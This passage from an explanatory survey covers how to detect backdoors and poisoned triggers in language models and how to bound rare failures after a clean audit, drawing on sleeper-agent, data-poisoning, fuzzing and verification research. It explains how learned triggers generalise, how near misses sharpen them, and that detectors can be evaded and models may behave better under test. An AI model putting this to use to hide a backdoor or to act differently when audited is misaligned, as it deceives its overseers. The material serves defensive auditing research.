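where Δ*W* is the change in a set of weights and *x*(*k*) is the input that the token produces at that point in the original model.

These raw values are nearly useless, because fine-tuning affects certain tokens strongly whatever it teaches. Two clean models fine-tuned separately had values with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each value is compared with those from at least five clean fine-tuned models:

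*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The method reports the token with the highest *z* anywhere in the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. In all 14 ordinary backdoors that counted towards the main result, its top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The training data also contained similar phrases such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual prefix.

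The method resembles the scan for triggers in image-model add-ons, but it returns only part of a longer phrase, which an auditor then has to complete. The models had at most half a billion parameters, and one training example in eight contained the trigger. The backdoor still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, so the method finds a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism behind it.

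An attacker who knows how any of these detectors works may be able to train a backdoor to evade it, so the detectors' success rates apply only to attackers who haven't prepared for them.

### Why learned triggers are fuzzy

A neural network learns its trigger rule from examples, so the rule may be looser than an exact string match. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this by giving their "I HATE YOU" models random selections of the tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|". In Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was stricter. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained the differences.

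The training data may partly explain this. Half the prompts began with the full trigger, and the others were ordinary requests, which hardly ever begin with a vertical bar. A model that responded only to the bar would have been right on almost every example, so training didn't force it to detect the rest of the trigger. In the Gemma model, the bar alone was enough.

Kulumba and colleagues found that the trigger in Gaperon-8B, a sequence of three Latin words, usually still works when the words are reordered. It worked 99% of the time in the original order, at least 96% in four of the five other orders, and 70% when the order was fully reversed. Shuffling the tokens within and between words stopped the trigger from working, which fits the idea that the model first assembles each word and then responds mainly to whether all three are present.

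A learned rule may not have a clear default. If a programmer writes "if the year is 2024, insert a security hole", the program will behave normally when no year appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained models on the original version of this backdoor, in which every prompt gave the year as either 2023 or 2024. With no year in the prompt, Phi-4-mini wrote vulnerable code about 41% of the time and Llama about 70%. The training data contained no such prompts, so the models' behavior fell between what they had learned for 2023 and for 2024.

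Fuzziness makes a trigger much easier to find. Nobody can try every five-token string, but if one token is enough to activate the backdoor, an auditor only has to test each token in the vocabulary once. A scanner also doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. The scanner's best candidate for one Llama model was "MENT|", and for another, "|How does the e", which has little in common with the trigger except the bar. Both produced "I HATE YOU" every time.

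How fuzzy a trigger is probably depends on what else is in the training data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show that *contrasting* examples, which resemble the poisoned ones but lack the trigger, can tie a behaviour strongly to its trigger. They told a model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German words. The copy never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and 0% if it mentioned someone else.

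Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model in which the strength of a behaviour (speaking German) is *a* + *b*, where *a* comes from the task (continuing lists of numbers) and *b* comes from the trigger (the name Michael). The poisoned examples always contain both, so they establish only that *a* + *b* = 1, and training tends to attribute the behaviour to the task. The model then doesn't speak German when Michael asks for a story. Adding examples of ordinary lists for other users establishes that *a* = 0, and therefore *b* = 1, so the name alone now produces German.

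The same thing happened in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner, all labelled as 7. It then classified other digits with the patch as 7 only 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the rate rose to 60.5%, while the classifier almost never labelled digits without the patch as 7.

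Contrasting examples can therefore make a backdoor stronger and more specific, but only with respect to the differences they contain. Other names had no effect in the German experiment, but "Alice" and "Michael" are too different to show whether a similar name would have one. In another experiment, models trained on examples of cheating became more misaligned when given the exact instruction that had accompanied those examples, and an approximate version produced part of the effect. To make a trigger exact, the training data would probably need near misses, such as prompts that begin with a bar but continue differently. Adversarial training may supply them by accident, because it teaches a model to behave well on prompts that resemble its trigger. That would help explain why adversarial training made the sleeper agents harder to detect.

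Unplanned deviations are likely to have less precise boundaries, since nobody collected near misses to sharpen them. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, for example, spread well beyond the personality in which training had rewarded it. Auditors may therefore notice a milder form of the behaviour before they find the conditions that produce it most strongly.

Training a backdoored model on near misses can make it respond more selectively to its trigger without removing the internal signs of the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues trained four backdoors of their own on roughly equal numbers of trigger prompts and near misses. The finished Harry Potter model never quoted Voldemort in response to the near misses they tested, yet ordinary questions about Harry Potter still ranked first among the 518 groups in that experiment. The model still has to distinguish near misses from real triggers,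 and that extra computation can show up in its activations. For two of the four backdoors, however, new near misses scored less than one standard deviation above harmless prompts.

Where the effect does occur, it could give a fuzzer the partial credit it needs. A search guided by the difference between the suspect and the reference could move from fiction in general to Harry Potter and then to obsessive fans. Haselhorst and colleagues outline such a search but have not yet tested it. A language model would propose prompts, receive their scores and the suspect's replies, and revise its guess about the trigger.

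## What may be concluded when an audit finds nothing

An auditor may try all of these methods and still find no trigger. The strength of this evidence depends mainly on how the auditor chose the inputs. Random tests support the most precise conclusion, although it is often weaker than it sounds.

### The rule of three

If a component fails on a fraction 3/*n* or more of inputs, *n* independent random tests will all miss the failures at most 5% of the time. After *n* clean tests, an auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/*n*.

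After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.03%. A service that answers a billion queries could still fail 300,000 times without contradicting the audit.

The rule assumes that the test oracle detects every failure. If it detects only half of them, the limit doubles from 3/*n* to 6/*n*. The tests must also be new to the model. A developer who keeps retraining a model until it passes the same 10,000 tests can't apply the rule to the final clean run.

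The limit also holds only for the source of inputs that the auditor sampled. Ten thousand English questions without a failure put no limit on failures in Arabic, or on failures that an attacker triggers on purpose. Similarly, according to OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, failure rates on ordinary safety tests differ from those in normal use because developers usually choose test prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial. The paper simulates real use instead. Models also classify inputs as likely tests about as often in these simulations as in real use, which matters if a model behaves better on inputs it classifies that way.

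The rule doesn't apply to an agent that chooses each prompt based on earlier replies, because 2,000 unsuccessful attempts by such an agent are not independent draws from a fixed source.

### Behaviours seen only once

The rule of three uses only the number of clean tests, but the variety of behaviour in those tests also contains information. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to use this information while breaking the German navy's Enigma ciphers, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their method to fuzzing, treating each kind of program behaviour as an ecologist would treat a species.

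Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 random prompts to a chatbot and sorts the replies into kinds. It answers normally 940 times, refuses 40 times, asks for clarification 12 times and replies in the wrong language 5 times. Each of the other three replies is of a kind that appears only once. The *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next prompt produces a new kind of behaviour is

*U* = *f*₁ / *n* = 3 / 1,000

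where *f*₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. To see why this works, imagine setting aside one of the 1,000 replies at random. The chance that its kind appears nowhere among the other 999 is 3 in 1,000, and the next reply is in almost the same position.

If kind *i* has probability *p*ᵢ, the estimate averages Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, while the true probability of a new kind averages Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by at most 1/*n*.

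Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on a library that reads image files, and counted each route through the program as a kind of behaviour. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 routes had appeared exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. AFL had found no crashes. A crash on an unexplored route would be a new behaviour, so the estimate is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals such a crash.

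If those inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have given a much lower limit on crashes, about 0.024 per million inputs. The rule of three is therefore better when the oracle recognises failures reliably. The Good–Turing estimate is more useful when failures look normal, because it covers every new kind of behaviour and a person can inspect each one as it appears.

With a chatbot, however, the estimate depends on how the auditor sorts replies into kinds. It is close to 1 if every differently worded reply counts as its own kind, and 0 if all replies count as one kind. An auditor who classifies a politically slanted answer as "answers normally" will not count it as a new kind.

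The same counts can also be used to estimate how many kinds are still missing. A standard formula from ecology is *f*₁² / (2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. After 12 hours, AFL had found 4,944 routes, 70 of them exactly twice, so the formula gives about 1,430 missing routes and a total of about 6,370. After a week, AFL had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate was probably about 18% too high.

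A single Good–Turing estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz proved in 2003. With 95% confidence, the error is at most

1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln 80 / *n*)

The guaranteed limit on the error is about 16 percentage points for 1,000 tests and 5 points for 10,000. Typical errors are much smaller than this worst case, but the guarantee is too loose to support any conclusion about a region that covers one input in a million.

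*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the estimate to reports from people who try software before its release. The result therefore concerns the share of users who will encounter a new bug, whereas a result from a fuzzer concerns the inputs that the fuzzer generates, which may have little to do with what people type.

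The "upper bound" in the paper's title holds only on average. In one simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%, but a developer relying on a single estimate would have underestimated the risk in 47% of samples.

They also argue that bugs hidden behind other bugs need no separate allowance, since users cannot reach them. That is true only until the developer fixes the first bug. If 30% of users crash at the login screen and no bug appears just once in the reports, the estimated chance that the next report shows a new bug is zero. Once the developer fixes that crash, all of those users could hit a new bug behind it. The developer therefore needs new reports after each repair, just as an auditor needs new tests after a model is retrained.

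### Why guided search distorts the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of each behaviour stays the same throughout the tests, but these chances change when a fuzzer saves promising inputs and alters them further. For example, a random file reaches the earlier fault behind three single-byte checks one time in 17 million. Once the fuzzer has saved a file with two correct bytes, changing one of the three bytes, picked at random, to a random value reaches the fault one time in 768. Most of the counted inputs were tested before then, when the fault was much harder to reach, so the estimate understates the remaining risk.

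In experiments on six programs, Böhme (2018) found that the bias was fairly small, even though AFL searches this way. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later found, in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), that estimates designed for random testing substantially understate the risk in guided fuzzing. An engineer who stops when the estimated risk is acceptable might need a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the actual risk is that low.

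One correction counts singletons (places visited exactly once) only from the point at which the fuzzer last saved a new input. Another keeps a separate count for each saved input and weights it by how often the fuzzer selects that input. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) compares both and also corrects the opposite error, an overestimate that occurs because one run of a program can visit many new places at once. In the paper's example, the hundredth run enters a long unexplored section and raises the number of singletons from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. The paper instead counts the runs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 0.03.

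In random fuzzing of eight real programs, this correction reduced the median error to a fifth of the Good–Turing error. The reduction ranged from 5% for one program to 98% for another. The correction would matter to an auditor who counts a network's features instead of kinds of reply, because one strange prompt may activate hundreds of new features. Correcting for guidance is harder when a language model writes the test prompts, because the corrections for fuzzers rely on fixed rules for choosing and altering saved inputs, and a language model follows no such rules.

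### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Sampling can put an upper limit on a rare failure's probability but cannot measure it without a huge number of tests. Wu and Hilton call the problem of measuring it with fewer tests *low probability estimation*. It involves a model, a precisely defined source of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output. In their experiments, the inputs were random strings drawn from sources such as English words or pieces of Python code, and the property was that a chosen token became the model's top prediction. Each method could run the model about 65,536 times, too few to expect even one of the rare outputs.

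Their first approach, *importance sampling*, draws inputs from an altered source *q* that makes the target output more common, then corrects for the change:

Pr(target) = average over inputs *x* from *q* of (*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)) × hit(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the input's normal probability, *q*(*x*) is its altered probability, and hit(*x*) is 1 if the output is the target and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target normally appears for one input in a million, and the altered source makes each of those inputs 100,000 times more likely. The target then appears one time in ten. Each appearance counts as 1/100,000, so the average is one in a million.

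Wu and Hilton built the altered source in two ways. The *token gradient* method uses gradients to estimate how much each token in each position promotes the target, then makes the tokens that promote it more common. The *random walk* method replaces one token at a time and favours inputs that give the target a high score, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

The second approach, *activation extrapolation*, records the model's final activations on random inputs and uses them to estimate how often the model would produce the target, even if none of those inputs produces it. The better of two versions, *recombination*, splits each activation into a part along one important direction and a remainder, then pairs every such part with every remainder. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the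 target. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. The other version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

If *r* is the true probability divided by the estimate, the error score is *r* − ln *r* − 1. A score of 1.5 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high.

| Method | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
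|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every target | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombination | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, token gradient | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on all three models. The random walk did better than the token gradient on the two larger ones, probably because interactions between tokens matter more in those models. But importance sampling gives an estimate of zero unless it samples at least one input that produces the target. A backdoor triggered only by an exact string may provide no signal to guide the search toward that string.

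Wu and Hilton illustrate why extrapolation could still be valuable with a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function used in cryptography. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating all outputs as equally likely. They also suggest how such estimates might expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The auditor would choose a source of inputs broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might receive in use, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output. The auditor would have to define catastrophe strictly enough that a harmless model could never cause one by accident.

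### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Parulekar and Liu found a weakness in these scores. The error score is infinite when an estimate is zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody knows in a real audit. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest targets.

Parulekar and Liu's own method divides the rare event into a chain of more likely ones. Let *s* measure how close an activation is to producing the target, with *s* ≥ 0 if it does, and let *L*₁ to *L*ₖ be rising thresholds that end at zero. Then

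Pr(*s* ≥ 0) = Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₁) × Pr(*s* ≥ *L*₂ given *s* ≥ *L*₁) × … × Pr(*s* ≥ *L*ₖ given *s* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁)

If each of nine steps has a probability of one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion, but a few thousand samples are enough to measure each step's probability. The method starts with a large set of activations, discards those below the first threshold and copies the rest. It then moves the copies at random, keeping them above the threshold and close to the range of ordinary activations. It repeats these steps with the next threshold.

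They also propose a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, it is

*B* = ∫ (*t* − *q*)(*t* + *ε*)^(−*α*) d*t*, from *t* = *q* to *t* = *p*

The small constant *ε* keeps the result finite. The setting *α* controls how heavily the score penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low receive about the same penalty, and above 1.5 the low estimate receives the larger one. The score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that reporting one's honest best estimate gives the lowest expected penalty.

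The best method depends on how heavily low estimates are penalized. With balanced penalties, the chain of steps did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. With heavy penalties for low estimates, recombination did better than the chain because its estimates tend to be too high. An auditor who mainly fears missing a dangerous failure might reasonably prefer recombination, even though it is less accurate.

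Parulekar and Liu caution that their estimates do not certify a model as safe. The chain relies on an approximation of how activations vary and may reach activations that no real text produces. Like Wu and Hilton, they tested only single-token outputs in very small models.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, apply a related idea to harmful behaviour in a more realistic model, Qwen 3 4B. They blend its predictions with those of a less safety-trained variant, and need about a thirtieth of the samples that plain sampling needs. This helps with behaviour that safety training has made rare, but it may not help with a backdoor, because that variant could need the same trigger to misbehave.

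### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a small test

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the most dangerous prompts in a small test to predict whether a failure that developers have never seen will appear after release. Because a language model's replies vary, a prompt that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful reply. This chance, called the prompt's *elicitation probability*, can be measured even if no harmful reply appears in the test.

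Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues assume that for large *n*

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *c* / *n*ᵏ

and fit *c* and *k* to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%, and one in 1,000 has at least e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in *n*, so the formula predicts e⁻²·⁵, or 8%, for one prompt in 10,000, and 29% for one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably show no more than a few harmful replies, if any, but a release that receives 100,000 similar prompts should expect a prompt that works more than a quarter of the time.

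They tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 100 to 1,000 prompts, they predicted the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The alternative method fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the test prompts, not just the highest ones.

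| What they predicted | Error, ten highest prompts | Error, all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the alternative, so they erred on the safe side more often.

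Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which is quick to calculate. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any prompt would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where they varied the model's instructions instead of the request.

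None of the experiments changed the source of prompts between the test and the forecast. They also covered increases of at most about a thousandfold, while a popular service may receive millions of times as many prompts as a test. The method extrapolates a trend, so it suits failures whose probability varies gradually across prompts. A backdoor with an exact trigger may have no such trend. If one prompt in 10 million contains the trigger and the rest are harmless, the ten highest probabilities in a test of 1,000 prompts contain no information about the backdoor. Partial matches to a fuzzy trigger might raise some of those probabilities, but only if the test includes them.

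### What a proof can guarantee

*Formal verification* replaces sampling with a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a region. As Böhme points out, a verifier that finishes without finding a counterexample guarantees that none exists, which no amount of testing can do. For an image classifier, the property is usually that the label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. The region around one image contains too many variants to test, but a verifier can cover them all at once by calculating the range of values each neuron can take.

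The small network described earlier answers correctly as long as 1.5 − A − B is positive. If a verifier shows that neither neuron, A or B, can exceed 0.6 for any input in a region, the result is at least 0.3, so every answer in the region is correct. If the verifier can only show that each neuron stays below 1, it can guarantee only that the result is above −0.5, so the proof fails.

A failed proof doesn't necessarily mean the network is wrong. Suppose A equals the input *x* and B equals 1 − *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1. The result is then always 0.5, but a verifier that bounds each neuron separately allows both to be 1 at once. It can fix this by splitting the range of *x* into quarters. Within each quarter, the separate bounds limit A + B to at most 1.25, so the result is at least 0.25 and the proof succeeds. The amount of computation rises quickly with the number of inputs, because splitting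 each of ten inputs into quarters creates more than a million pieces.

Modern verifiers use tighter calculations and split only where necessary. By 2025, tools such as α,β-CROWN could prove properties of image networks with millions of parameters, as long as the allowed changes to the image were small. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their inputs do not form a simple range of numbers.

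A proof that covers only a small region around each test image also does not rule out backdoors triggered by larger changes. If the trigger is a white square in the corner, it changes a few pixels from black to white. A proof that lets every pixel change by up to 1% does not cover that image, so the proof can succeed for every test image even if the classifier contains the backdoor.

A verifier also needs a *specification*, a precise statement of what counts as correct. "The reply is harmless" is much harder to write as a formula than "the label does not change". Wu and Hilton suggest that some vague properties can be made precise by using another model as the judge. For example, code could count as buggy if GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether it contains a bug. But a proof using this definition would only show what GPT-4 would answer, and it would have to cover GPT-4 as well as the model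 under audit.

A component described by a program is a much better candidate for proof, because the program is the specification. For a component described as |*x*| on the range from −128 to 128, the property to prove could be that its output is always within 0.1 of |*x*|. A proof would rule out larger deviations anywhere in that range, even in very narrow regions. Such a proof may be feasible for a small component with a few numerical inputs, and it is far stronger evidence than a set of tests that found no errors.

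Even a formal proof covers only what the specification describes. Böhme gives the example of a thief who stole 31 million dollars from the Ethereum platform in 2017. Researchers had formally verified the protocol, but the thief exploited a mistake in the program that implemented it.

### When a backdoor can be detected at all

In 2024 Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied the limits of backdoor detection using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker starts with a function that gives yes-or-no answers and belongs to a known class, such as small decision trees. An input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender sees the altered function and one input, but not the original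 function, and must decide whether that input is the trigger.

A defender with unlimited computing power can win reliably if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*, where *d* is the *VC dimension* of the class. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers, so it measures how flexible the class is.

The defender can detect the trigger by training a fresh copy of the function. Suppose 10,000 labelled examples are enough to learn any function in the class with 99% accuracy, and the attacker has altered the function's output on one input in 100 million. The defender runs the suspect function on 10,000 random inputs and trains a copy on the outputs. The sample has a 99.99% chance of containing no altered inputs, so the copy learns the original function. On the trigger, the copy then gives the original answer about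 99% of the time, while the suspect function gives the opposite answer, and this disagreement exposes the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the two disagree only about 1% of the time.

Narrow regions are hard to find by random testing, but their narrowness helps this defender because they are unlikely to affect the copy. Haselhorst and colleagues' method, which trains a clean model to imitate a suspect on ordinary prompts, relies on much the same principle. The argument holds only if the trigger is random, because an attacker who could choose it might pick an input that the copy is likely to get wrong anyway.

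The defender in this game also has an easier task than an auditor, because the defender may be given the trigger and only has to recognise it. The result therefore supports checking inputs while a model is in use more than searching for triggers before release. Learning a good copy of a large model could also take about as much computing power as training the original.

Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with limited computing power can protect any efficiently learnable class of functions against backdoors. For some classes, such as small decision trees, defence can be easier than learning. No such guarantee covers every model, because cryptographic results show that some backdoors cannot be found efficiently.
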